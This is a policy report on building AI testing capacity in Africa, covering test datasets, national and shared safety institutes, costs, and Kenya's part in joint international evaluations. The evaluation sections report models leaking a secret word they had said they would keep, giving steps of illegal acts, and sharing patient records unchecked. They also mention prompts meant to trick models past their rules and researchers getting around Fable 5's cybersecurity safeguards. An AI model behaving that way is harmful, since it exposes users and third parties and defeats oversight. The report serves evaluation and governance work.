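The dissertation is unclear about what a licence would mean. In one passage, the agency certifies only that a developer followed the right process, but in another it certifies that the system is safe. The difference would matter a great deal to a patient who sued after a mistake.

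Gitau also suggests that models should interpret at least 20 African languages with 90% accuracy. Testing 20 languages with 400 items each would take 8,000 labelled items, and a model that scored 92% in one language could still have a true accuracy slightly below 90%. Under a single pass mark, a misspelt greeting and a wrong dose also count equally. Clinicians would do better to set a separate, much lower limit on the rate of dangerous mistakes.

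Gitau acknowledges that political instability and lack of money could make the scheme hard to run, and proposes a regional regulator as a cheaper alternative. The scheme would also need a stronger legal basis for sharing records. The dissertation cites section 37 of Kenya's Data Protection Act, but that section deals mainly with the commercial use of personal data and does not oblige hospitals to prepare anonymous records for others.

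### Datasets built without a new law

Several programmes have started to collect African language data without waiting for legislation. Namibia opened a National AI Institute on 23 September 2026, and one of its four centres is for datasets. According to iAfrica, the datasets centre responds to a 2025 assessment that found a shortage of training data in the country's indigenous languages. The institute is based partly on a Cabinet decision, not on a dataset law.

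The centre's remit could easily include test data, but the assessment that led to its creation was about training data. The government has published no budget, staff numbers or timetable, and it is not known whether the centre will release its datasets. The centre would be a good place to try reserving part of each new dataset for testing, since it has no existing practices to change.

Other efforts include Masakhane's African languages hub, 26 projects funded through the LINGUA Africa programme, and ATLAS Umoja, an initiative of the mobile operators' association GSMA. iAfrica lists these and Namibia's centre among the few initiatives on the continent that focus clearly on datasets. Masakhane has the clearest record in testing. The OECD credits its community with open benchmarks covering more than 100 African languages and says that the United Kingdom and other development partners support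 it.

These programmes show that researchers can produce a lot with consent, volunteers and grants, but their data still have some legal problems. *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets* (Kolobe and Monyebodi, 2026) scored 249 African language projects on their copyright status, licence, legal basis and whether anyone had analysed the intellectual property. It rated 144 of them (58%) as medium risk.

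This student project measured how well datasets document their legal position, not how likely someone is to sue. Reducing much of the risk it found may not require a new law. Dataset creators can often reduce it by stating where their material came from, what contributors agreed to and which licence applies.

Funding is a harder problem. *Building low-resource African language corpora* found that many people were keen to contribute to help their languages, but that large collections needed paid work. It also reports that the team wanted more help from intellectual property specialists. A budget line could pay for both without changing the law.

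### What legislation would add

Officials and experts from 12 African countries discussed AI rules at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026. The OECD, which helped organise it, concluded that governments should review their existing laws before writing new ones, and that strengthening enforcement may work better than creating new institutions. This advice is sensible for test data too, because South Africa's copyright bill has taken more than seven years since Parliament first passed it, while a small team could build the Dholuo test in a few months.

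New legislation would be most useful where consent and money are not enough to obtain test data. For example, banks and telecom companies have thousands of reports of fraud, including the messages that deceived people. The companies have little reason to share these reports and may fear breaking privacy law if they do. A statute could require them to give an approved testing body an anonymised sample each year, and protect them from liability if they followed the rules.

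A team can write realistic medical test cases with clinicians, as Kenyan researchers have done, but it may overlook mistakes that appear only in ordinary hospital records. Legislators could let a few supervised researchers work with those records inside the hospital or a secure government facility. The researchers would take out only the finished test cases.

A law could also create a reason to use the tests. If a health ministry had to test every clinical chatbot on local cases before buying it, developers would want access to good tests, and the ministry would have a reason to pay for their upkeep. A set of tests that nobody has to use may be out of date within two years, especially if its hidden questions leak.

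Some of this could go into laws that parliaments are already considering. Kenya could restore the protection against restrictive contracts in its copyright bill and add a sentence to its data policy about testing models abroad. Both changes would remove reasons for a university's lawyers to refuse, though neither would produce any test items. Meanwhile, the ministry of health could commission the first 400 clinical cases under existing law, with invented patients and a written agreement to keep the answers private.

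## National institutes or a shared African one, and who pays

Those clinical cases need to be rerun whenever a developer changes its model, which takes an institution with staff, computers and steady funding. By late 2026, four African bodies had AI safety or closely related work in their remit, but none appears to have itself designed a test and run it on a frontier model.

| Body | Basis | People and money | Testing so far |
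|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya's AI Safety Institute | Membership of the international network; no firm commitment in the 2025 national strategy | A team, but no computing power of its own | Wrote tasks and marked answers in joint exercises |
| Eswatini's AI Safety and Standards Centre | Partnership between the standards authority and AICE Africa | Staff training planned | None; the laboratory is a proposal |
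| Namibia's National AI Institute | Cabinet decision | Undisclosed | None reported |
| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance | University researchers; British and Canadian aid | Research on risks; testing tools in development |

### Kenya's institute

Only Kenya's institute has experience of joint testing, but the institute's origins are hard to trace. Kenya joined the international network of institutes at the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. Philip Thigo, the special envoy for technology, represented the country, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. The government launched its national AI strategy four months later. According to the summary in CIPIT's *Kenya’s Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan*, the strategy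 commits the government to "potentially develop a national AI risk and safety institute".

Kenya therefore joined a network of institutes before its own strategy committed it to having one. This helps explain why Segun and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that Africa had no institute, while Adan and colleagues say Kenya's has a permanent team and a mandate of several years.

The joint test reports give some idea of the size of Kenya's team. Adan and colleagues estimate that four Kenyans co-wrote each of the two reports to which Kenya contributed. By their count, the exercise that included the phishing tasks had as many authors from Kenya as from the EU's AI Office and more than from Japan (three), but far fewer than from Singapore (12) or Australia (14). At least two of the Kenyans who worked on that exercise, Stephanie Kasaon and Michael Michie, also have posts at technology firms, so some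 of the team may work for the institute only part-time.

The institute's place in government is still unclear. Kenya's Cabinet set up a standing committee on AI on 30 June 2026, and a draft policy would add a steering committee, a statutory council and a secretariat in the technology ministry. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* describes all four bodies but doesn't mention a safety institute. The AI Bill that a Senate committee wants to delay would create an independent AI Commissioner, who would appoint the office's staff, according to Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026). A commissioner with that independence could criticise a ministry more safely than a team that depends on a special envoy. But Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?* warns that the commissioner and the ministry's new bodies could compete. The data protection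 commissioner has also drafted guidance on AI.

Funding for Kenya's AI strategy is also uncertain. Capital FM found no dedicated allocation for it in the 2026/27 budget, although CIPIT said in 2025 that the government was fully committed to the 152 billion shillings (about $1.18 billion) the strategy would cost over five years.

### Eswatini, Namibia and Cape Town

The Eswatini Standards Authority and AICE Africa, which provides the AI expertise, launched their AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane on 27 October 2026. They will first modernise the authority with an AI platform that helps staff handle standards, certification and inspections. Training for auditors and regulators will follow. A laboratory that would test AI systems against African languages and conditions is at the proposal stage, according to allAfrica. The centre may eventually certify AI systems too, but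 it first needs validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation.

A standards authority is a sensible host because it already inspects and certifies. The two international standards the partners plan to use are less suited to testing models, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing its risks. A hospital could follow both and still use a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in siSwati, so the laboratory will need its own tests. According to The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, the laboratory would develop shared assessment methods and benchmarking resources, which regulators in other countries could also use.

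Namibia's National AI Institute is closer to an innovation agency than a safety institute. Besides its datasets centre, it has centres for research and development, software development, and support for start-ups. None of them has safety testing as its stated purpose. The institute's founders want it to connect Namibia's existing researchers and computers instead of duplicating them. That is reasonable in a country of about three million people that already has a national AI council and several training programmes. iAfrica points out that the plan will work only if those organisations treat the institute as a hub rather than a competitor.

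In August 2026 Namibia's agriculture ministry cancelled a N$40 million contract with the American firm 6th Grain for AI crop monitoring, after a review found that the contract did not meet legal and procedural requirements. The review did not object to the software. The ministry's decision points to an advantage for AI testing in Namibia, because a ministry that will cancel a contract over procedure might also cancel one over a bad test result.

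The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security opened at the University of Cape Town on 28 September 2025. According to the university's *Research & Innovation Focus*, the hub's researchers are developing ways to red-team models trained in Africa and small tools that detect disinformation in African languages. They are also expanding the supply of graphics processors for safety research. The hub belongs to a university and no government has to listen to it, so it is not an AI safety institute in the usual sense. But academics are usually freer than civil servants to publish criticism.

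Kenya, then, has testers without computers and Cape Town has researchers who are acquiring them, while Eswatini and Namibia still have mostly plans.

### South Africa's withdrawn policy

The Cape Town hub works in a country without a national AI policy. South Africa's government withdrew its draft on 26 April 2026 because of the invented references, and iAfrica reported that the World Bank then left the country off its map of states with a national AI strategy. Officials could have prevented this by looking up each reference, one of the simplest checks of an AI system's output.

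An earlier framework, which the government released for comment in 2024, had a provisional section on safety and security. Segun and colleagues quote its calls for "robust cybersecurity protocols" and for frameworks to identify and reduce the risks of AI. A ministry could adopt both without creating a body that tests models.

Public consultation on the new draft from Benjamin Rosman's panel is not due until January 2027, so any safety institute the draft includes is unlikely to have a legal basis and a budget before late 2027.

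### What testing costs

Ireri and colleagues estimate that a project needing 50 million tokens could cost $6,000 a month. They use a price of $10 per million tokens of output, which they give as a minimum for leading models in early 2026. At that price, 50 million tokens would cost $500.

In their note on the calculation, Ireri and colleagues refer to Artificial Analysis, a website that compares models and prices, but do not explain the difference. They say their figure leaves out extra models, input tokens and troubleshooting, so these cannot account for it. Twelve months at $500 comes to $6,000, so they may have labelled a year's cost as a month's.

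The lower figure makes a small testing programme look much more affordable. At 1,000 tokens per answer, 50 million tokens would cover 50,000 answers, enough to ask a model the 400 hidden questions in the Dholuo fraud test 125 times.

Tests of agents use far more tokens. If an agent wrote 100,000 tokens for each of the 156 tasks in the joint exercise, one run would cost $156. Running the tasks four times on five models in three languages would cost about $9,400. Agents also reread their earlier steps, so input could cost more than output. An ambitious institute could therefore spend $6,000 a month, though not on the project that Ireri and colleagues describe.

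The error matters most when an institute is choosing between paying for a developer's service and buying hardware for open models. The table shows how many months of service the institute could buy with the money the hardware would cost, using hardware prices from Ireri and colleagues.

| Hardware | Price | Months of service at $500 a month | Months of service at $6,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
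| Machine for a mid-size open model | $4,500 to $9,000 | 9 to 18 | about 1 |
| Second-hand cluster for the largest open models | $40,000 to $300,000 | 80 to 600 | 7 to 50 |

If renting costs $6,000 a month, even a cluster might pay for itself within a year. At $500 a month, the most expensive cluster would take 50 years, long after it was obsolete. The comparison also leaves out electricity, repairs and the staff to run a cluster. A small institute should therefore buy the small machine, if any, and share or rent the rest.

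Ireri and colleagues suggest saving money by compressing large open models to fit on cheaper machines. Compression stores each of a model's numbers less precisely, for example in four bits. This can change the model's behaviour, so testers should check a sample of their results on the full version, especially if a hospital uses that version.

People will usually cost more than computing. Assuming an average of $40,000 a year per person, including overheads, an institute with ten staff would spend $400,000 a year on them. Model access would add 1.5% to that at $500 a month, or 18% at $6,000 a month.

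A research fellowship in Cape Town with links to the hub trains fellows for about $20,500 each, 46% of it for the stipend, according to the organisers' appeal on Manifund, a site that raises money for such projects. They had money for six fellows and room for up to nine more. Filling those nine places would cost about $185,000, less than many of the clusters in the table cost.

### Proposals for a shared institute

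Several researchers think African countries should share the cost. The institute that Segun and colleagues propose would serve the whole continent. It would test models, set up local teams to deal with particular problems such as misinformation, and help national regulators build their skills. Segun and colleagues do not name a host or estimate a budget. They also want the African Union to run its annual safety forum for at least ten years, and to use it to negotiate with global technology companies on behalf of all 55 members.

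Wiaterek and colleagues propose starting with the Africa AI Council, which the Smart Africa alliance initiated and a summit in Kigali endorsed in April 2025. The council would first ask existing African experts to form a temporary working group, which could begin at once. The group would draft a common African position on AI risks and represent the council abroad. A permanent task force would then check whether models in use meet safety standards and help countries set up their own units. As those units matured, the task force would become a forum for them to exchange methods.

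This plan is the most practical of the three because it sets out what to do first and lets the shared body shrink as national ones grow. Wiaterek and colleagues also suggest building on one of three possible hosts: Action Lab Africa, the ILINA Program or the MIND Institute at the University of the Witwatersrand. Wiaterek's co-author Cecil Abungu is affiliated with ILINA, which is a reason for the council to invite other candidates, though it doesn't make ILINA a bad choice.

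The council may be poorly suited to oversee the task force. Wiaterek and colleagues expect the council to focus on developing an African AI industry and to avoid strict regulation. If the task force found a serious fault in a popular product, it would embarrass the people promoting that product. The task force would therefore need its own budget and the right to publish without the council's approval.

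Orembo prefers an institute that operates through the African Union. It would build on the Union's existing data policy framework and AI strategy, and civil society organisations would help run it. Orembo's main argument is that Africa's 54 countries differ so much in money, infrastructure and regulation that most could not sustain a sophisticated testing institute of their own.

### National teams or one laboratory

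The strongest arguments for a shared institute are cost and talent. If each national team needed a computing cluster for only two days a month, 15 teams could share one. Much of the work also needs to be done only once. For example, Tanzania can use a Kenyan evaluation result on fraud in Swahili.

Africa also has few people who can do this work. The same people already appear in its research papers, expert panels and joint exercises. If every government opened an institute, the institutes would mostly hire each other's staff, and a small country could lose its only specialist to a richer neighbour.

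Wiaterek and colleagues also expected a regional body to be faster, noting that plans for national AI governance usually run for a year or two, or longer. This has not happened so far. In July 2026, more than a year after their proposal, Orembo was still arguing for a regional institute, while Namibia and Eswatini opened national bodies within five weeks of each other that autumn. A national launch needs only one government's approval, whereas a continental institute needs agreement on a host, a director and a formula for contributions. But an institute that opens quickly may not start testing quickly. Eswatini's laboratory, for example, is still only proposed.

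National and shared institutes are vulnerable to political pressure in different ways. A minister can cut a national institute's budget after an unwelcome report on the government's own software. No single minister could do that to a shared institute with dozens of members, but the members might agree to keep it away from subjects that embarrass many of them, such as police surveillance. The institute could then have far more freedom to criticise American companies than African governments.

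The clearest advantage of national bodies is that they are close to regulators. Eswatini's centre is part of the authority that issues certificates. Kenya's communications regulator has a sandbox where companies try out new AI products under supervision, and testers could examine those products before they reach the public. An institute in another country could send a report but could not order a bank to hand over its loan records. This closeness is not automatic, though, because several Kenyan bodies are competing for authority over AI and a tester in Nairobi may not know which one to warn.

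These considerations favour one shared laboratory with small national teams. The laboratory would own the cluster, negotiate with developers and test for dangers that are the same everywhere. Each national team would choose what to test locally, read the laboratory's reports and explain them to the hospital, bank regulator or ministry that has to decide. Smaller African medicines agencies already use larger agencies' assessments in a similar way.

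At the same assumed cost of $40,000 per person, a laboratory of 60 people and teams of three in all 54 countries would cost about $8.9 million a year. Ten people in every country would cost $21.6 million, and still no country would have a cluster. Neither figure includes buildings, travel or hardware, and experienced testers may cost much more. But the cheaper arrangement would cost the whole continent a little more than the $7.7 million that Ethiopia budgeted in one year for its AI institute, which mainly develops tools.

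African governments could try this without waiting for a treaty. Kenya's testers could ask to use the graphics processors in Cape Town, run their fraud tasks on a few open models there and share the results with Eswatini's auditors. That would take a contract between two institutions and perhaps a few months. The partners would also learn whether they can agree on who makes decisions before anyone builds a headquarters.

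### Who pays now

Most of the traceable money comes from abroad. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) support the Cape Town hub through their AI4D programme. According to IDRC, the hub is the programme's twelfth AI laboratory at an African public university and the first to specialise in policy and governance. iAfrica reported amounts for other projects that Britain announced at the same time, but not for the hub.

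One of those projects is the £2.75 million AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, to which the FCDO contributes £1 million. The UK government describes it as part of a $7.5 million collaboration with Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Two research organisations, J-PAL and IDinsight, will use the money to run field experiments that measure whether AI tools help people in Africa and Asia. Such experiments can reveal harm in everyday use, but they will not show whether a model would help someone plan an attack.

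An IDRC call for research on the social and economic effects of AI in Africa gives an idea of the usual funding terms. The University of Cape Town lists it at CAD 1 million for 36 months, about CAD 333,000 a year. That would pay for a small team but not a computing cluster as well.

Foreign governments also help pay for the policies under which African institutes will work. Britain is funding the drafting of Kenya's AI policy, according to iAfrica's *Kenya Launches AI, Emerging Technologies Committee to Draft National Policy*. Germany, the European Union, Canada and Britain were partners in developing Kenya's AI strategy. The largest offer is a $1 billion initiative for AI projects in Africa, which the United Arab Emirates announced in November 2025. In The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*, Michael Michie says Kenya would benefit most if the money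 went to computing power, cloud capacity and AI in public services. AI testers could use some of that computing power if the agreements reserved time for them.

Foundations are the main source of independent grants, and some let researchers design their own work, as the Hewlett Foundation did for Sunbird AI. Other grants have conditions that do not suit testing. The Lacuna Fund, which helped pay for the IrokoBench language tests, requires open data and public results. This is a good rule for most research, but a team that wanted to keep its test questions secret from developers would need an exemption.

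AI companies mostly give credits for their own services. Adan and colleagues compared the published terms of the programmes that African projects used and found that none renews automatically. OpenAI and Anthropic give access for one project at a time, after which researchers must apply again. Amazon's research credits run for 12 months, and Google's expire at the end of each cycle. The IrokoBench team had to combine five short-term sources, each with its own application.

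Kenya now has a broader arrangement with one developer, Anthropic. *Kenya, Anthropic advance responsible AI collaboration*, a September 2026 report by the Kenyan broadcaster KBC, describes a joint agreement on skills, research, public services, healthcare, and AI safety and evaluation. The report gives no funding amounts. The agreement could help Kenyan testers learn how a frontier company works, but the institute may have to publish unfavourable findings about Anthropic's models.

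### Why project money is a poor fit

Adan and colleagues studied twelve African projects, all of which relied on money or access that would expire. They argue that such funding can produce a good evaluation but not a lasting ability to evaluate. Testers have to examine new versions of a model, and they improve as they learn how systems fail in particular places. When a project ends, the staff leave and take much of that knowledge with them.

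A team with a two-year grant might spend six months hiring and another six writing and checking its questions, leaving a year to test models before the money ran out. If a developer released a much more capable model a month later, the questions would still exist, but nobody would be employed to run them or to notice that they had become too easy.

Adan and colleagues found no African project that combined a permanent team, a mandate of several years and dedicated computing power, although Kenya's institute lacks only the computing power. They therefore want governments and international bodies to provide several years of funding for institutions that have their own computers and control what they test.

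However, some groups have kept going on short grants. Masakhane's researchers have produced benchmarks for years, and they added newer models to AfroBench after its first release. A community with many volunteers and partners can evidently keep working after a project ends. But it can also decide to work on something else, which a public institute with a duty to warn hospitals cannot do.

An institute with permanent funding can keep producing reports that nobody uses. Funders could address this risk by paying for five years and arranging an outside review in the third. The reviewers would ask whether any regulator or buyer had changed a decision because of one of the institute's tests. If none had, the funders would have two years to reform the institute or close it in an orderly way.

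### Freedom to criticise the funder

Adan and colleagues treat a grant as fully under the evaluators' control, unlike company credits, because the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the agreed period. The distinction is fair for that period, but evaluators who hope for another grant may still avoid offending the funder.

| Source of money | Usual terms | Whom the institute may hesitate to criticise |
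|---|---|---|
| Developers' credits | One project or a fixed amount | The developer |
| Foundations | One grant at a time, sometimes for several years | The foundation and any company that shares the cost |
| British and Canadian aid | Fixed periods, such as 36 months | The donor governments and their own AI institutes |
| The national budget | Usually a yearly decision | Ministries, the police and companies with government contracts |
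| Contributions from many African states | No scheme yet | The largest contributors |

Some conflicts of interest are less obvious than a company paying for a test of its own model. Britain supports the Cape Town hub, finances Kenya's AI policy and runs an institute that leads joint tests. A Kenyan or South African researcher who thought those tests were badly designed would have to say so to a major funder. Foundation money can also be tied to the industry, since Google.org contributes to the Lacuna Fund.

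Foundations without ties to AI companies probably give an institute the most freedom to test foreign models, followed by aid. For auditing a government's own systems, foreign money is safer than the national budget, although a hostile government could dismiss the findings as foreign interference. Domestic money gives an institute more legitimacy and a better chance of lasting. No source is best for everything, so an institute should have several and cap each at, say, a third of its income.

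African governments could pay their share without much difficulty. One thousandth of the cost of Kenya's AI strategy is about $236,000 a year. A government could also reserve 1% of each large AI contract for testing the product. For Namibia's cancelled crop-monitoring contract, that would have been N$400,000, enough for a modest test of whether the system could recognise a failing crop.

Institutes should also get access to models from developers without relying on them to pay salaries. A written agreement can let the developer correct factual errors and request a short delay to fix a dangerous fault, but not stop publication. Kenya could set an example by publishing the terms on test results in its agreement with Anthropic before its institute has any results to report.

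## What exchange with developer countries has delivered so far

Kenya has belonged to an international network of AI safety institutes since November 2024, while its agreement with Anthropic dates only from September 2026. The network's other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Because Kenya is the only African member, most of the evidence on exchange with developer countries, the third recommendation by Ireri and colleagues, comes from its experience.

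Singapore, which has no frontier developer, has been Kenya's closest partner in the network. It led the tests on languages and fraud and ran them on Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit. A country can therefore learn testing methods from a partner that builds no frontier models. But only developers can give access to unreleased models, and their governments can stop them.

### From safety to measurement

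In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflects the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK took over as coordinator.

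The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the US standards agency NIST, hosted the San Diego meeting. In a February statement, NIST (2026) promised that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Other members presumably look after their own interests too, so Kenya should expect help mainly where its partners also gain.

In the same month, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which lists eight principles that members agreed on, including clear objectives, repeatable tests and estimates of uncertainty. The last is that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. This supports Kenya's case for testing in Kiswahili, but it doesn't commit anyone to funding those tests.

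The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers automatically scored tests, mainly of what a model can do. It leaves out agents, red teaming, tests of what a model tends to do, and advice on writing new tests. The phishing test in Kiswahili involved agents, measured refusals and included new tasks, so the guidance largely doesn't cover Kenya's most original work.

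Some of the advice is still useful to a small institute, such as comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample and keeping test questions private where possible. The guidance doesn't settle whether versions of a test that use less computing power count as good practice, a question that matters more to African institutes than to most.

Members also published their own papers. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists one each from Singapore, Canada and France, and none from Kenya. The French paper advises evaluators with little money to first identify the decision a test should inform, then start with a light test and go further only if it finds something. The network plans to work on guidance for agents next, which would give Kenya a chance to contribute what it learned from the fraud tasks.

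### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint testing exercises. The second and third also had cybersecurity parts, which Britain led. The table covers the parts on languages, fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Multilingual test, February 2025 | Agent test, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan | Singapore |
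| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models, one closed and one open |
| Languages | 14 in one of three benchmarks | 10 | 9 |
| Size | Three benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language |
| Kenya's recorded role | None | Marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili | Also wrote ten fraud tasks and translated |

In the pilot, American testers gave Meta's Llama model a general knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. Adan and colleagues found no documented African role in that analysis.

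*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual test of safeguards in ordinary conversation. Institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime, as well as attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran the models, and speakers of each language decided which answers were acceptable. Across languages, one model gave acceptable answers an average of 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%.

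In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, depending on the kind of harm. The Kenyan annotators also noticed failures that a count of refusals would not capture. In one case, a model gave some of the steps for an illegal act before noting that it was illegal. In another, a model said it would not reveal a secret word and then revealed it. Some answers to Kiswahili prompts came back in English or repeated the question.

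A Kenyan bank could not use these results to choose a model, because Vij and colleagues name the two models but do not say which one got which score. The organisers published the prompts and scoring tools, and both models have open weights, so Kenya's institute could repeat the Kiswahili part and publish each model's scores if it had the hardware and staff. The models are now old, so it would be more useful to run the same prompts on newer ones, though their developers may have trained them on those prompts.

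In the agent test, the larger model handled 51% of all Kiswahili tasks safely and the smaller one 20%. This gap is again about 31 points, while the gap between English and Kiswahili, averaged over both models, was only about 5 points. For a buyer in Nairobi, the choice of model may therefore matter more than the language, but this is only a rough indication because each model was run once on so few tasks.

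Both models did worse with openly malicious requests for private information than with requests for fraud. The larger model refused 21% of 29 such requests for private information, and the smaller one refused none. Seah and colleagues report that the larger model complied with requests to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had agreed. A hospital that connects an agent to its records would need its own controls on what the agent can send.

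### Automated judges in Kiswahili

In the multilingual test, the automated judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15.0% of Telugu cases, but on no more than 5% of Kiswahili cases. In the agent test, two other judges disagreed with the Kenyan annotators on 38% and 42% of cases.

Both judges disagreed with the annotators on the Kiswahili records more often than a judge that failed every record without reading it would have. The annotators failed about 65% of the records, so such a judge would have disagreed with them in only about 35% of cases. Deciding by coin toss would have led to disagreement half the time.

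Agents are harder to judge than chatbots because a judge has to follow several steps and decide whether a half-finished fraud counts as harmful. The earlier multilingual test may also have understated how often annotators disagreed with the judge. The Japanese team noted that annotators could see the judge's verdict while they worked, which may have led some of them to agree with it. The organisers put the verdicts in a separate file for the agent test, so part of the increase in disagreement may come from a better method.

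The errors were also uneven. In Kiswahili fraud tasks, one judge disagreed with the annotators on 22% of the larger model's records and 53% of the smaller model's. A tester relying on that judge could not compare the two models fairly, however many tasks the test included.

An institute can discover such a problem by having a Kiswahili speaker check just 50 answers. If a judge is wrong in 40% of cases, the measured error rate would usually fall between 26% and 54%, which is imprecise but enough to show that the judge is unusable. The Kenyan team recommended investing in annotators who are fluent in Kiswahili and adjusting the judges for the language. Until someone adjusts the judges, every Kiswahili test of this kind will need people to mark it.

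### From marking answers to writing tasks

Kenya marked answers in the second exercise and wrote fraud tasks in the third, along with the simulated tools the agents needed to carry them out. It also helped analyse the records of the cybersecurity tests. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks, and no public document shows Kenya running a model in any of the exercises.

Adan and colleagues recorded what each institute did in each exercise. The table summarises the second and third exercises.

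| Institute | Second exercise, February 2025 | Third exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led a part and ran models | Led a part and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led a part and ran models | Led a part and ran models |
| Japan | Helped to lead a part and ran models | Translated tasks and marked answers |
| Australia | Ran models | Ran models and proposed new measures |
| France | Supplied a cybersecurity benchmark | Supplied tasks and ran models |
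| South Korea | Translated prompts and marked answers | Ran models with different settings |
| EU AI Office | Commented on the analysis | Ran models |
| United States | Commented on the analysis | Did not take part |
| Canada | Translated prompts and marked answers | Translated tasks and marked answers |
| Kenya | Marked answers | Wrote tasks, translated and marked answers |

The official accounts sometimes disagree about countries' roles. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan as a third lead of the agent test. Seah and colleagues list only Singapore and Britain as leads of its two parts, and Adan and colleagues follow their account. The pilot's report names only the leads, so Kenya may have made a contribution that it does not record.

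Canada's role was similar to Kenya's. Its institute translated and marked answers in Cantonese and Farsi, wrote the analysis for both languages and helped with the cybersecurity records. Like Kenya's, it has no documented model runs. It also has no documented new tasks, so by this count Kenya had more say in the design than Canada.

Adan and colleagues conclude that national income does not fully explain who runs the models. The record of the United States, the richest member, is consistent with this. It only commented on the cybersecurity analysis in the second exercise and took no part in the third. Participation can also depend on how an exercise is organized, because other members have little to run when the lead runs everything on one platform.

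Poverty could still be the reason in Kenya's case. Canada could have paid for computing but may have preferred to concentrate on languages, while Kenya may have had no choice. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the documents which of these reasons explains an entry in the table.

The test's low cost is better evidence that money is not the whole explanation. One run of the Kiswahili tasks might cost about $156, plus the cost of input, which even a poor institute could afford. The institute would also need permission to use the model, a working copy of the software and someone with time to fix the errors, and these depend partly on how the lead organises the exercise.

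France and South Korea show how a member can go further. Neither has documented model runs in the second exercise, but both ran their own variations in the third. The French team tested a model on its own computers and rewrote the instructions for the automated judge. The Korean team repeated the test on several open models of different sizes and with different settings. Kenya could run a similar variation on one small open model without asking the leads to change their tests.

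### The terms of a fair exchange

Adan and colleagues propose conditions for joint tests. The table compares four of them with Kenya's position in the agent test and lists what a lead institute might gain or risk by agreeing to each.

| Condition | Kenya's position | Possible gain for the lead | Possible risk for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to models and computing | No record of it | Independent checks of its results | Different settings make languages harder to compare |
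| Leadership of one kind of harm, including the scoring | Wrote tasks but did not set the scoring | Tests of harms it would have overlooked | Less uniform standards |
| Written terms that last several years | None published | A partner that can test new models quickly | A commitment beyond its own budget |
| The right to publish separately and reuse tasks and tools | Credit as authors, but no documented right | Outsiders who find its mistakes | Criticism, or leaks of private questions |

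They also want organisers to check automated judges in every language. The leads already accept this in principle, because the network's own guidance recommends comparing automated judges' ratings with people's. The checks would directly benefit the leads too, since an automated judge that works badly in Kiswahili makes the lead's report less reliable as well as Kenya's.

The most serious objection to direct access is that it could make results harder to compare. When Singapore runs every language on one platform, differences in scores are less likely to come from differences in equipment. But the organisers can keep that advantage and still let other countries run models. In the multilingual test, Singapore ran all ten languages, while Australia and Japan separately ran their own. Kenya could do the same for Kiswahili, and a large disagreement with Singapore's results would show that the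 method needed checking.

The risk of leaks depends on the material. A list of Kiswahili phishing requests could help a few fraudsters, but a detailed test of whether models can help make a biological weapon could do far more damage. A lead can reasonably share the phishing list and withhold the weapons test. It should state in writing what it will and won't share before the exercise begins, because a partner who learns the rules only afterwards cannot plan to repeat the work.

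Even if a company has let a lead institute, such as Singapore's or Britain's, test an unreleased model, Kenya would need the company's consent to test it too. Open models avoid this problem, so they are the obvious place to start.

The leads depended on Kenya's team to mark the Kiswahili answers and had no reliable automated substitute. Kenya could offer annotators and new fraud tasks for the next exercise on condition that its own staff run some of those tasks. A lead that refused would have to find other Kiswahili speakers who understand both AI testing and Kenyan fraud.

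### American control over access

The United States government gets access to models on terms that no African institute has. CAISI has testing agreements with AI companies, and NIST (2026) explained in May that developers often provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. This lets testers see what a model can do, whereas an outsider who gets a refusal cannot tell whether the model could have done the task well. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and staff from across the US government may take part.

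On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to build a voluntary framework for companies to share their most advanced models before release. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department issued a much less targeted one, telling Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. This followed reports that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. The new order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic had no reliable way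 to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

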